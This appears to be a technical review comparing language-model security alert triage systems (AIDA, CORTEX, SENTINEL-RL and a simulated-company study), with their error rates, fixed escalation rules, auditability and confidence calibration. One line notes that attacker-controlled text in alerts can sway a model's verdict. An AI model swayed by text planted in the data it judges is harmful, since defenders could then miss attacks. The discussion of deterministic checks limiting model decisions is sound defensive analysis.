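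### What AIDA achieved, and which parts mattered

With GPT-4.1, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

AIDA's precision of 94.8% depends on the share of alerts that belong to an attack. In the sample, 18% did, far more than most teams see. AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If only one alert in a thousand were part of an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%.

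The researchers also ran versions with some roles removed, on 300 of the alerts. The last role listed makes the final decision.

| Roles | Attack alerts closed, of 54 | False escalations, of 246 | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist, Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist, Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Strategist, Adversary, Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

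Without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision, and false escalations rose from one to nine. F1 also fell, by too much to attribute to chance in the choice of alerts. The full design's lead over the other two versions could be due to chance.

The most surprising result is in the first row, where the Strategist alone closed 7% of the attack alerts while using only slightly more text than Direct-Prompt, which closed 40% on the full sample. Most of the improvement therefore came before the Adversary challenged the thesis. The full run supports this, since the Strategist had already found all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA escalated. The Adversary and the Judge usefully cut false escalations from 43 to 12, and all 31 of the Judge's reversals closed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the Judge never used its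 power to ask for more evidence.

The Strategist most likely succeeds because of its instructions. The researchers tell it that a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary escalation, and that a search that finds nothing is not evidence that an alert is benign. They also tell it that, for scans, the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack. This advice suits a benchmark in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from scans of a web server. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The Executor's tidier search results may also have helped, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

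A second scenario from the same institute gave similar results with the same prompts. It had 337 alerts, 20 of them from an attack that also involved data theft. AIDA missed one attack alert and escalated two harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.927. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a directory scan, found nothing beyond the original alert, and convinced the other two roles not to escalate. Because all three roles relied on this poor search, separating them didn't help much.

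The choice of model matters a great deal, even when the written standard for closing an alert is the same. On the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B missed as many attack alerts and escalated as many harmless ones as GPT-4.1, for the same F1 of 0.952. A team could run a model of that size on its own hardware and keep its logs in-house. Two larger models did worse. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but escalated 31 harmless ones, and GPT-OSS 120B escalated only 5 harmless alerts but closed 21 of the attack alerts. A team that sets its policy in a prompt can therefore change the policy by changing the model, whereas a condition in code would stay the same.

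Tsegai and colleagues ran the five simpler approaches only with GPT-4.1, so we don't know how a current model would do with them. Jajodia and colleagues found that some kinds of structure matter less as models improve. In their tests of incident analysis, an explicit instruction to reason before each action helped GPT-4o a lot but made no significant difference to GPT-5. Splitting an investigation into separate questions helped both models. Newer models may therefore close fewer attack alerts than GPT-4.1 did, even without AIDA's full structure, but that needs testing.

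### Two fixed rules on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA only with other uses of a language model. Their breakdown of the sample by detection rule allows a simpler comparison. Wazuh's rule 31101 fires when a web server returns an error code in the 400 range, such as "page not found". Rule 31151 fires when one address causes many such errors. In the sample, all 187 alerts from the first rule and all 33 from the second were attack alerts.

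A fixed rule that escalated both kinds and closed everything else would therefore have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false escalations:

| Method | Attack alerts closed | False escalations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Escalate rules 31101 and 31151 | 5 | 0 | 0.989 |

The last row is a calculation from the published counts, not an experiment. The two rules were chosen after seeing which alerts were attacks, and the row covers only one scenario. The calculation shows that the sample is easy to sort by rule name alone, so a high score on it is weak evidence that an agent can investigate.

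But hindsight isn't the whole explanation. Uetz and colleagues ranked the Wazuh alerts from the same scenario by the severity that the rule writers had assigned in advance. A randomly chosen attack alert ranked above a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. Their combined risk score, with weights set on other datasets, did almost as well at 98%. The score needs no language model and can process about 413 alerts a second on one core of a desktop computer. Uetz and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a more resource-intensive method, including a language model, compare it with a baseline like this.

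The same paper shows that such a result may carry over poorly to other networks. Severity alone did no better than chance on alerts from a real company's servers, where the researchers had simulated an attack. It scored 53%, barely above chance, on another simulated network.

The two-rule policy would have a similar problem on an ordinary web server. Broken links, old bookmarks, search-engine crawlers and badly configured programs all produce errors in the 400 range. The simulated employees evidently produced few or none. Elastic gives its rule for a similar pattern, *Web Server Potential Spike in Error Response Codes*, a low severity and a risk score of 21. For another web-error rule, *Potential Spike in Web Server Error Logs*, it advises analysts to check whether the sender is a known scanner or a scheduled internal test. If a company's web server produced 2,000 harmless errors a day, escalating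 every alert from rule 31101 would overwhelm the analysts.

Rule 31151 should hold up better, because it fires only after many errors from one address. Landauer and colleagues found that it detected both kinds of web scan in all eight variants of the scenario and raised no false alarms in the five hours of normal activity they checked in each. But simulated employees generated that activity, and on a real site a crawler or an internal test could trigger the rule. Its 33 alerts are 15% of the attack alerts in the sample, so it would score badly on the benchmark, but any one of them could have led an analyst to the intruder.

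The two rules also miss the alerts that an analyst would most want to see. The counts suggest that the five attack alerts they miss are three from the service scan and two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA escalated one of the two administrator-rights alerts. If alerts flagged by the two rules were always escalated and AIDA decided the rest, the combination would close 4 attack alerts, fewer than the rules or AIDA would alone, but it would keep AIDA's 12 false escalations.

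## CORTEX: numeric cut-offs inside a pipeline of several agents

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage pipeline that researchers at George Mason University built with the security company Fluency Security. Unlike AIDA, the pipeline has a separate escalation criterion for each kind of alert, and several of these criteria are numeric cut-offs. If any part of the pipeline escalates, the whole alert is escalated.

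### The four stages

In one of the paper's case studies, a user logs in from London at 10:15 and from New York at 10:45. CORTEX handles the alert in four stages:

1. The orchestrator starts the run and passes results from one agent to the next.
2. The behaviour analysis agent matches the alert to one or more workflows. This alert mentions several internet providers, so it goes to the workflow for impossible travel.
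3. That workflow's evidence agent queries the company's systems and retrieves the account's recent logins, with places and providers.
4. The reasoning agent compares the evidence with the workflow's criterion. Nobody covers 5,500 km in half an hour, so it escalates the alert and writes a report with the verdict, the reasons, the addresses and accounts involved, and follow-up questions.

CORTEX labels the alerts it escalates "actionable" and sorts the rest into expected behaviour, faulty detection rule, faulty data and insufficient evidence. The last category is risky because an alert that CORTEX can't explain then counts as needing no escalation.

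### The criteria

The main text of the CORTEX paper gives criteria for seven workflows and the appendix prints the prompts, but the criteria and prompts don't always match. The last column of the table below shows whether a script could recheck the decision from the fixed fields of the finished report, without relying on the model's free-text reasons.

| Workflow | Criterion in the main text | Criterion in the prompt | Can a script recheck it? |
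|---|---|---|---|
| Credential change | An established user adds or removes a login method | Any removal, or an addition unless the account is new | No, the kind of change is missing |
| User creation | The account gets elevated privileges | The account has administrator rights | Yes |
| Cloud login | Risk score above 1,000 with recent activity | Risk score above 1,000 and at least one recent high-risk event | No, the score is missing |
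| Impossible travel | Logins over 500 miles apart in an infeasible time | The model weighs distance, time and innocent explanations | No, distance and time are missing |
| File access | Risk score above 1,000 from an uncommon site | Risk score above 1,000 | Yes |
| Login to online software | Three or more abnormal triggers | Three or more recent matches of one Salesforce rule | Yes |
| Command line | An administrator runs malicious code | The same | No, the user's status is missing |

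The appendix has three more prompts. One covers guest accounts, one escalates every alert from the security vendor Coro, and one lets the model judge any alert that fits no other workflow. Wei and colleagues call the criteria calibrated but don't explain how they chose the numbers.

Some escalation criteria exclude real attacks. If malicious code runs on an ordinary employee's laptop, the command-line workflow does not escalate the alert, even when the model has correctly classified the code as malicious. None of the four categories for other alerts fits this case either.

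The workflows also treat missing information differently. CORTEX escalates an alert about an added login method if the directory has no record of the user, but it doesn't escalate an alert about a newly created user who is missing from the directory, because it can't establish that the user is an administrator.

### Code or model?

The main text does not make clear whether ordinary code or the language model applies the criteria. It assigns the checks to the evidence agents, while the appendix assigns them to the reasoning agent. The appendix suggests that the model applies them, since each criterion is a sentence in a prompt for gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the paper describes no code that compares the answer with the cut-off.

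For file access, the prompt has gpt-5-mini find a risk score in the alert and compare it with 1,000. One line of code would do the same job:

```
actionable = alert.file_rule.risk_score > 1000
```

The model will usually get such a comparison right, but it could pick the wrong number, because an alert has both a total risk score and a score for each rule that fired. The login prompt includes a reminder not to use the total.

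Suppose an auditor finds that CORTEX dismissed a login with a score of 1,400. If code applied the criterion, the query must have returned no recent high-risk activity, and the auditor can check that. If the model applied it, the model may also have misread the score, miscounted the events or found a reason to make an exception, and its written explanation may not show which of these happened. The auditor also can't use the log to separate the verdict from the policy's decision, because the model produces both in one answer.

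The model may have to supply part of the criterion. The prompt for credential changes depends on whether an account is "new" but does not define the word. A sample report uses a limit of 30 days, which is not in the prompt.

Most of this would be easy to fix. The model could answer only the questions that need judgement, such as whether a command is malicious, and record each answer in its own field. Code could then apply the criterion to those fields and log the result.

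### One escalating workflow is enough

Doctors face the same choice when they combine several tests for one disease. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, analyse the rule that one positive test makes the diagnosis positive. If k independent workflows each escalate a share f of harmless alerts, the share that at least one of them escalates is

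1 − (1 − f)^k.

If three workflows each err independently on 5% of harmless alerts, about 14% of those alerts (1 − 0.95³) will have at least one error. Alerts in the CORTEX data typically contain two to four rule matches. If each match led to its own workflow, the share would range from about 10% to 19%. To keep the total at 5% with three workflows, each could err on only 1.7% of harmless alerts.

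The rule also catches more attacks, because an attack alert gets through only if every workflow misses it. Suppose each of the three workflows catches 70% of attack alerts. The next table uses the formula for independent tests and the limits that Böttcher and colleagues give for dependent tests.

| How the workflows' errors relate | Harmless alerts escalated | Attack alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
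| They never coincide | 15% | 100% |
| They are independent | 14.3% | 97.3% |
| They always coincide | 5% | 70% |

In a queue of 1,000 alerts that includes 20 attack alerts, one workflow would escalate 14 attack alerts and 49 harmless ones. Three independent workflows would together escalate 19 or 20 attack alerts and about 140 harmless ones, or roughly 17 extra reviews for each extra attack alert. If their errors always coincided, the second and third workflows would add cost without changing which alerts were escalated.

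Correlation can differ between harmless alerts and attacks. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that under this rule positive correlation among healthy patients reduces false alarms, while negative correlation among ill patients increases the number of cases found. A security team would therefore like its workflows to misjudge the same harmless alerts but miss different attacks. The workflows may well share false alarms. For example, an employee on a business trip can set off both the cloud-login and the impossible-travel workflow, which leads to only one review. But both workflows may also miss an intruder who connects through a server in the employee's home town.

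Using one language model for every workflow adds another source of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are more strongly correlated between models that come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured the effect with copies of the same model. The models read transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and had to infer which of two conventions each player used for hints. Where there was evidence, GPT-5.4-mini misjudged 32% of players. Three independent readers with that error rate would all be wrong 3.4% of the time, but three copies of the model were all wrong 16% of the time. For the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 0.15% and 9%.

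Those copies all read the same transcript, but CORTEX's workflows have different prompts and often different evidence, so their errors should overlap less. Using several models may also help a little. A team of different Claude models was less accurate on average than copies of Opus 5.5, but its three readers were all wrong at the same time slightly less often, at 7.5%.

Another drawback of the rule is that evidence from one workflow that explains an alert can't cancel a suspicion raised by another. AIDA's separate judge can dismiss a suspicion after weighing the objection to it.

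### Results, and a mislabelled error rate

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on recorded investigations from companies' security operations centres, treating the analysts' final decisions as correct. They compared it with a single model that answered from the alert alone and with a single agent that could use the same tools as CORTEX. The last column is calculated from their published scores.

| System | F1 on actionable alerts | Reported false-positive rate | Median time | Actionable alerts missed |
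|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 28 s | 35% |
| Single agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 44.6 s | 31% |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152.4 s | 22% |

A false-escalation rate is the share of harmless alerts that a system escalates. The paper instead defines its false-positive rate over "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Read literally, that phrase describes alerts that CORTEX dismissed but should have escalated, so a rate of 14.2% would describe missed alerts.

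The other scores show which reading is right. For each class of alert, the F1 score fixes the ratio of correct decisions to errors:

correct decisions in the class / all errors = F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

CORTEX scored 0.78 on actionable alerts and 0.86 on the rest, which works out to 1.77 correct escalations and 3.07 correct dismissals for every error. About 17% of its decisions were therefore wrong. Its false-positive rate of 14.2% determines how many of those errors were false escalations and how many were misses, and so what share of the test set was actionable. That share must be the same for all three systems, because they faced the same alerts. If the rate is the share of harmless alerts that were escalated, the results of all three systems imply that about 39% of the test set was actionable. If the paper's description of the rate is taken literally, they imply 39%, 42% and 43%, which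 differ too much for rounding to explain. The 14.2% is therefore almost certainly an ordinary false-escalation rate that the paper describes incorrectly.

The same calculation gives CORTEX a recall of about 78%. The paper lists recall among its measures but doesn't report it. CORTEX was built to escalate on any suspicion, yet it missed more than one in five actionable alerts. If it followed its own rule, no workflow called for escalation in those cases.

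As with AIDA, precision would be much lower in an ordinary queue, at about 5% if one alert in a hundred were actionable.

The comparison doesn't show why CORTEX did better. CORTEX used 23,600 tokens per alert, against 4,152 for the single agent with tools. The paper doesn't state whether the single agents had the same numeric criteria in their prompts. If they didn't, the criteria could account for much of the gain, particularly if the analysts who supplied the correct answers used similar criteria.

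CORTEX also does not test the escalate-on-any rule separately. The reported 14.2% is close to the 14.3% from the formula above only by coincidence, since the paper gives no error rates for individual workflows. If the saved records include each workflow's result, the researchers could test another rule, such as a majority vote, by recombining those results without calling the model again.

### Taking the decision away from the language model

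*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) goes further than adding numbers to a prompt by giving the decision to a separate program, trained by reinforcement learning. The language model writes the explanation. The system looks for lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine uses stolen accounts to reach others.

Fixed code starts an investigation when one machine attempts at least 25 logins within ten seconds. A neural network then condenses the logins around that machine into 64 numbers. The trained program uses these numbers to choose whether to query endpoint data, the user directory, threat intelligence or the firewall, or to give a verdict. Code blocks any verdict until the program has evidence from at least two sources. The trigger misses intruders who log in slowly.

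One language-model agent turns the result into a narrative for the analyst, and another, the critic, checks that enough evidence supports the proposed action, so a language model still has some part in the decision. In one part of the paper, reversible actions such as quarantining a mailbox run automatically once the critic approves. Elsewhere in the paper, every change to the company's systems needs a person's approval.

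The median case took 6.3 seconds, including 3.8 seconds to write the narrative. The reported precision was 0.91 and the recall 0.87 on logins recorded at Los Alamos National Laboratory during a red-team exercise.

These accuracy figures are hard to accept as they stand. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report testing on the last eight of the data's 58 days. But Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, notes that the red team stopped on day 30. The last eight days should therefore contain no labelled attacks, and recall can't be calculated without them. Either Vallabhaneni and colleagues misdescribe the test period or they used different labels.

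Training on these labels, as SENTINEL-RL does, creates another problem. According to Larroche, they all belong to one simulated intrusion, and nearly all of the malicious logins come from the same machine. A program trained on part of that intrusion and tested on the rest has an advantage no defender would have.

The paper also claims the best F1 score among comparable detectors, but its table lists SENTINEL-RL at 0.89 and a detector called LMDetect at 0.92. The other detectors' scores come from their original papers, which used different parts of the data. *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024), which introduced LMDetect, used a 30-day extract. Such differences can greatly change a detector's score. Euler, another detector in the table, had an average precision across all alarm thresholds of 5.2% in its developers' tests, but 0.02%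 when Larroche retested it on all remote logins after the first 41 hours.

SENTINEL-RL has one clear advantage over CORTEX for auditing. It logs the state of the network, the chosen action and the version of the trained program, so an auditor could in principle run the same version on the same input and check that it makes the same choice. Finding out why it made that choice is harder. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) cites SENTINEL-RL as evidence for keeping language models out of such decisions. Wild also co-wrote the SENTINEL-RL paper, and all three writers are affiliated with a company that develops systems of the kind the later paper recommends. Yet even that paper concedes that a decision can't be traced directly to the logins that produced it, because the path back runs through a learned encoder. The narrative can't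 show which logins mattered either, because the language model writes it after another program has made the decision.

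## A simulated company network: a risk threshold applied before the model

CORTEX and SENTINEL-RL report results for whole pipelines, which can't show how many attacks would have received a wrong verdict without the fixed rules. Canale measured this in November 2026 by giving language models alerts from a simulated company, with and without fixed rules. The main rule uses a risk score that ordinary code calculates before the model sees the alert.

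### The simulated company

Canale modelled the company on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 managed devices, and 23 services running on 166 servers. Together they produce about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources, including logins, commands, code reviews, database reads and network connections. Each event carries the identifiers that a real system would use to link logs, such as the user, device and job.

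The simulator adds 26 types of attack. In one, an account appears in Zurich and then in São Paulo 40 minutes later. In another, an engineer uses emergency access when there is no emergency. The simulator also adds legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as real emergencies, nightly backups and the launch of a new service.

The triage experiments use two-day runs. The detectors spend the first 12 hours learning what is normal, and Canale scores the remaining day and a half. During that time the company launches a service, reorganises teams and goes on holiday, and some logs arrive late.

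The simulator records which events belong to which attack, so Canale could count whole attacks as well as alerts. An attack counts as lost if it raised at least one alert and the model closed all of them. ALERT-BENCH could not measure this because it contains only one intrusion.

Canale compared the simulation with public data. The simulated computing tasks end in closely the same mix of ways as those in a real Google trace, but the simulated employees behave far more alike than real people do. The simulated company also logs everything and can link every log to the right person or service, which few real companies can do, so Canale treats the good detection results as best cases.

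### From signals to a risk score

Two kinds of detector feed the score. Rules look for known patterns and consult tables such as the on-call schedule and the device inventory. Behaviour baselines flag departures from what a particular person, device or service normally does. Each match produces a signal with a score s between 0 and 1, which the system discounts if the rule fires often:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

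Here f is the number of times the rule fires per day across the company. The system then updates the risk r of the person, device or service concerned:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If the weights were independent probabilities, r would be the probability that at least one signal is right. Each new signal closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so r never exceeds 1. Without new signals, r halves every six hours. The system raises an alert when r reaches 0.7, provided that two different signals contributed or one has a weight of at least 0.5.

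In an invented example, an employee's account connects from an unknown device. The rule for this has a score of 0.8 and fires twice a day, so the signal's weight is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. The same account then changes a production job at night. That rule also has a score of 0.8 but fires once a day, so the weight is 0.8/1.1 = 0.73. The next table shows how timing and rarity affect the result.

| Situation | Risk after both signals | What happens |
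|---|---|---|
| The signals arrive together | 1 − 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.91 | An analyst gets the alert without a model call |
| They arrive three hours apart | 1 − 0.53 × 0.27 = 0.86 | The model judges the alert |
| They arrive together, but each rule fires 30 times a day | 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.36 | No alert |

Over ten runs of the simulation, discounting frequent rules strongly rather than mildly cut false escalations from 290 a day to 30, while recall stayed at 62%. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false escalations rose from about 10 a day to 120, because harmless oddities piled up faster than evidence of attacks.

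A more complex version of the score also links people, devices and services that appear in the same events, and passes 40% of a signal's weight to direct neighbours. Weak signals on a laptop and a server can then add up in the score of the person who used both. With a limit of ten false escalations a day, the links raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems. For attacks within one layer, recall rose only from 63% to 66%.

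Canale describes these risk scores as useful for ranking alerts. They aren't probabilities, and the simpler version is poorly calibrated. A risk of 0.9 ranks an alert above those with lower scores, but it doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of an attack.

### The model as the only filter

Canale first let the model judge every alert that the simpler version of the score produced. The prompt contained the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and stated its confidence. A "benign" verdict closed the alert if the confidence was at least 0.7.

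In the day and a half that counted toward the results, the company suffered 73 attacks, of which 39 raised at least one alert. For 59 of the 114 alerts, the events shown to the model included at least one from an attack. Canale tried Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and the larger Gemini 4.

| Who decides | False escalations a day | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
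| Analysts see every alert | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |
| Flash-Lite with a stricter closing condition | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false escalations, but Flash-Lite missed 44% of the attacks that had raised an alert, and Gemini 4 missed 31%. Measuring only the analysts' workload would hide these misses. In all, Flash-Lite spared the analysts about 45 harmless alerts and missed 17 attacks, or one attack for fewer than three reviews saved.

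Neither model cited an event that was missing from the prompt, and more than half of the events they cited for real attacks belonged to the attack. The models had relevant evidence and judged it harmless. In ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, Tsegai and colleagues found that many wrong closures followed searches that returned nothing.

Removing the background on people and devices cut Flash-Lite's recall from 30% of all attacks to 21% without reducing false escalations. When Canale let the models investigate with tools instead of reading a prepared file, Flash-Lite's recall rose to 47%, but its false escalations rose from 2.7 a day to 18.7. Gemini 4's recall rose less, from 37% to 41%, while its false escalations rose from 3.3 a day to 9.3.

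Canale also simulated what would happen if the model's verdicts triggered a response. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. In another setup, a confident "malicious" verdict immediately isolated the affected account or machine, and a "benign" verdict closed the alert. The median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but the team contained only 17 attacks because the model had closed the alerts for many of the others.

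### Adding a closing condition

The last row of the table adds the closing condition shown earlier, which requires a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9. For Flash-Lite, this cut lost attacks from 17 to 11 and raised false escalations from 2.7 to 7.3 a day, an increase of about seven over the scored period. Most security teams would accept that trade, although the simulation's many attacks make it look better than it would be in practice.

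The result also depends on whether a team counts wrong closures or missed attacks. The condition prevented 14 of the 31 wrong closures, or nearly half, but revealed only 6 of the 17 attacks that analysts would otherwise have missed, or about a third. Some of the alerts it kept open belonged to attacks that an analyst would have seen anyway.

In the 11 attacks that remained lost, every alert that the model closed had a risk score below 0.9 and a confident "benign" verdict. The two requirements probably fail on the same attacks because an attack that leaves only faint traces gets a low risk score and also gives the model little reason to suspect it.

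### The complete pipeline

Canale then assembled a complete pipeline. It uses the linked version of the risk score and rules that ignore known harmless matches, so the model gets cleaner input. It also applies most of its fixed rules before the model runs:

```
if signal.score >= 0.9 and rule.fires_per_day < 5:
    escalate(signal)
elif alert.risk >= 0.9:
    escalate(alert)
else:
    verdict, confidence = model(alert)
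    if verdict == "benign" and confidence >= 0.9:
        close(alert)
    else:
        escalate(alert)
```

The first condition sends rare and severe signals, such as a program trying to break out of its container, to an analyst without waiting for other signals to raise the risk score. The second is the risk threshold, and the third is the confidence part of the closing condition. The risk part is no longer needed because any alert that reaches the model has a risk below 0.9.

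Canale ran the pipeline on three two-day simulations with 209 attacks. The detectors raised alerts for 127 of them. Of these, 102 (80%) had at least one alert that went to an analyst regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on that verdict, and the next table shows how different models did on them. The "local" models are versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that a company could run on its own hardware. Canale trained them on alerts from other simulated runs.

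| Model | False escalations a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None, analysts see every alert | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Local, one pass over the training examples | 2.2 | 15 |
| Local, one pass and then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Local, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 removed two thirds of the false escalations without missing an attack. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained events from an attack, out of 170 it closed in total, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The linked risk score makes this likely because it spreads an attack's evidence over several people, devices and services, each of which can raise its own alert.

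With this protection, analysts had to open 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 for the simpler score. A case file holds one person's or machine's alerts from one day. Canale suggests merging linked alerts into a single incident. That would save work, but if the model then gave one verdict for the whole incident, a single mistake could cause analysts to miss the attack. A team could avoid this by letting an incident close only when the model would have closed every alert in it.

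Canale generated three more simulations after finalizing the design, and Gemini 4 did not repeat its perfect score. It missed 4 of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. False escalations fell from 20.0 to 5.8 a day, much as before. These simulations are a fairer test than the earlier ones because they could not have influenced the design. The 4 missed attacks were a small share of the 128 that had raised an alert, so overall recall fell only from 59% to 57%.

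Attacker-controlled text can sway the model's verdict, but the policy limits the damage because most detected attacks reach an analyst whatever the model answers.

Gemini 4 did not always give the same answer to the same alert, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. In the main run it left one attack's only alert open, but it closed that alert when Canale scored it again. Flash-Lite gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts in a repeated run. An auditor who reruns Gemini 4 can't be sure of reproducing the original decision, so the system has to store the verdict when the model gives it. Anyone with the logged score can repeat the risk check and get the same result.

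### What each rule contributes

To separate the effects, Canale replayed the same alerts with the recorded answers, adding one rule at a time. This also required verdicts on the 114 alerts that the risk threshold normally keeps from the model, so Canale got those from Gemini 4. The next table shows how many of the 127 attacks that raised an alert were lost, calculated from the published recall. The local model is the one trained with a single pass.

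| Rules in force | Gemini 4: attacks lost | Gemini 4: false escalations a day | Local model: attacks lost | Local model: false escalations a day | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges every alert | 4 | 3.3 | 22 | 0.9 | 596 |
| Closing condition added | 0 | 5.8 | 19 | 2.0 | 596 |
| Fast path added | 0 | 6.0 | 15 | 2.2 | 596 |
| Risk checked before the model | 0 | 6.0 | 15 | 2.2 | 482 |

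(The last figure for Gemini 4 is 6.0 rather than 5.8 because the replay differs from the original runs by one harmless alert.)

The closing condition caught all four attacks that Gemini 4 would otherwise have missed, and it added 2.5 false escalations a day. It overrode 72 of the model's closures. Most of these must have been attack alerts, since there were only about 11 extra false escalations over the whole period. The fast path did not change how many attacks Gemini 4 missed, but it caught about four that the local model would have missed.

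Checking the risk score before calling the model did not change any decisions, because the closing condition would have stopped the model from closing those alerts anyway. It cut model calls by 19% and removed the typical 7.3-second wait for Gemini 4 on the riskiest alerts.

The rules guaranteed that 102 of the 127 attacks (80%) would reach an analyst, but most of those would have reached one without the rules. The first row of the table shows that with no fast path, no risk limit and a confidence cut-off of only 0.7, Gemini 4 would have lost 4 of the 127. The guarantee is more useful with a weaker model, and it would also matter if an update made a good model worse.

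Better alerts made a larger difference than the rules around the model. When Gemini 4 judged alerts from the simpler risk score, again without the stricter closing condition, it lost 12 of 39 attacks in one run. With alerts from the tuned rules and the linked score, it lost 4 of 127 across three runs, one of which used the same simulation. A team that loses attacks to wrong verdicts may therefore gain more from improving the alerts than from tightening the rules around the model.

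### Why stated confidence is a weak input

The confidence requirement in the closing condition had no effect on the three local models, which output 0.9 every time because all their training examples used that value. One missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model and another missed none, although their confidence scores were identical. Only the fast path and the risk threshold still kept these models from closing attack alerts.

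The Gemini models did vary their confidence, but it was not a very good guide to whether their answers were right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer given with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Flash-Lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

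Flash-Lite did even worse on general questions in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact wording in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Flash-Lite came last with a Brier score of 0.367. It answered 55% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.25 by stating 55% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Within each family the larger model usually did better, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

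Small models seem especially prone to this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Canale's local models have four billion, so varied training examples might not have been enough to make their confidence useful. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before they started. All of them were too optimistic, by 13 to 15 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2 and 38 to 41 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B also matched GPT-4.1 in AIDA, a design with no confidence cut-off, so a model can evidently be good at triage and still overestimate its own chances, at least on other tasks.

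*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, although the models did not lower their confidence enough on harder questions. Models that answer without a reasoning stage stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for reasoning models. A team might want a cut-off of 0.99 if it considers a missed attack as bad as a hundred wasted reviews, but many models rarely make distinctions that fine.

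Some designers try to define the confidence score in the prompt. Tsegai and colleagues tell AIDA's Judge to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. Canale recommends, but did not test, leaving confidence out of the training examples and calculating it outside the model's text, for instance from the probability that the model assigns to the word "benign", corrected against alerts with known outcomes. The correction would have to be repeated after every round of training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared such calculated scores before and after fine-tuning in 216 set-ups. The scores' calibration got worse in 112 and better in 104.

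### Setting the cut-off from data

A team can also use labelled alerts to choose the cut-off instead of picking a round number. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, does this for a related task, in which a model either names the technique behind an attack alert or leaves the alert to an analyst. The method, conformal risk control, scores alerts with known answers to find the cut-off at which wrong automatic answers should stay below a chosen limit. The measured error stayed within the limit in 90% of the combinations of six language models, three datasets and four limits.

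Li points out that such a limit can be empty. The share of all alerts that the system gets wrong automatically is

R = A × Q,

where A is the share it handles automatically and Q is the error rate among those. A system that handles nothing has R = 0. One that handles 5% of alerts and gets every one of them wrong still meets a limit of 5%. Li therefore requires a minimum level of automation as well as a maximum error.

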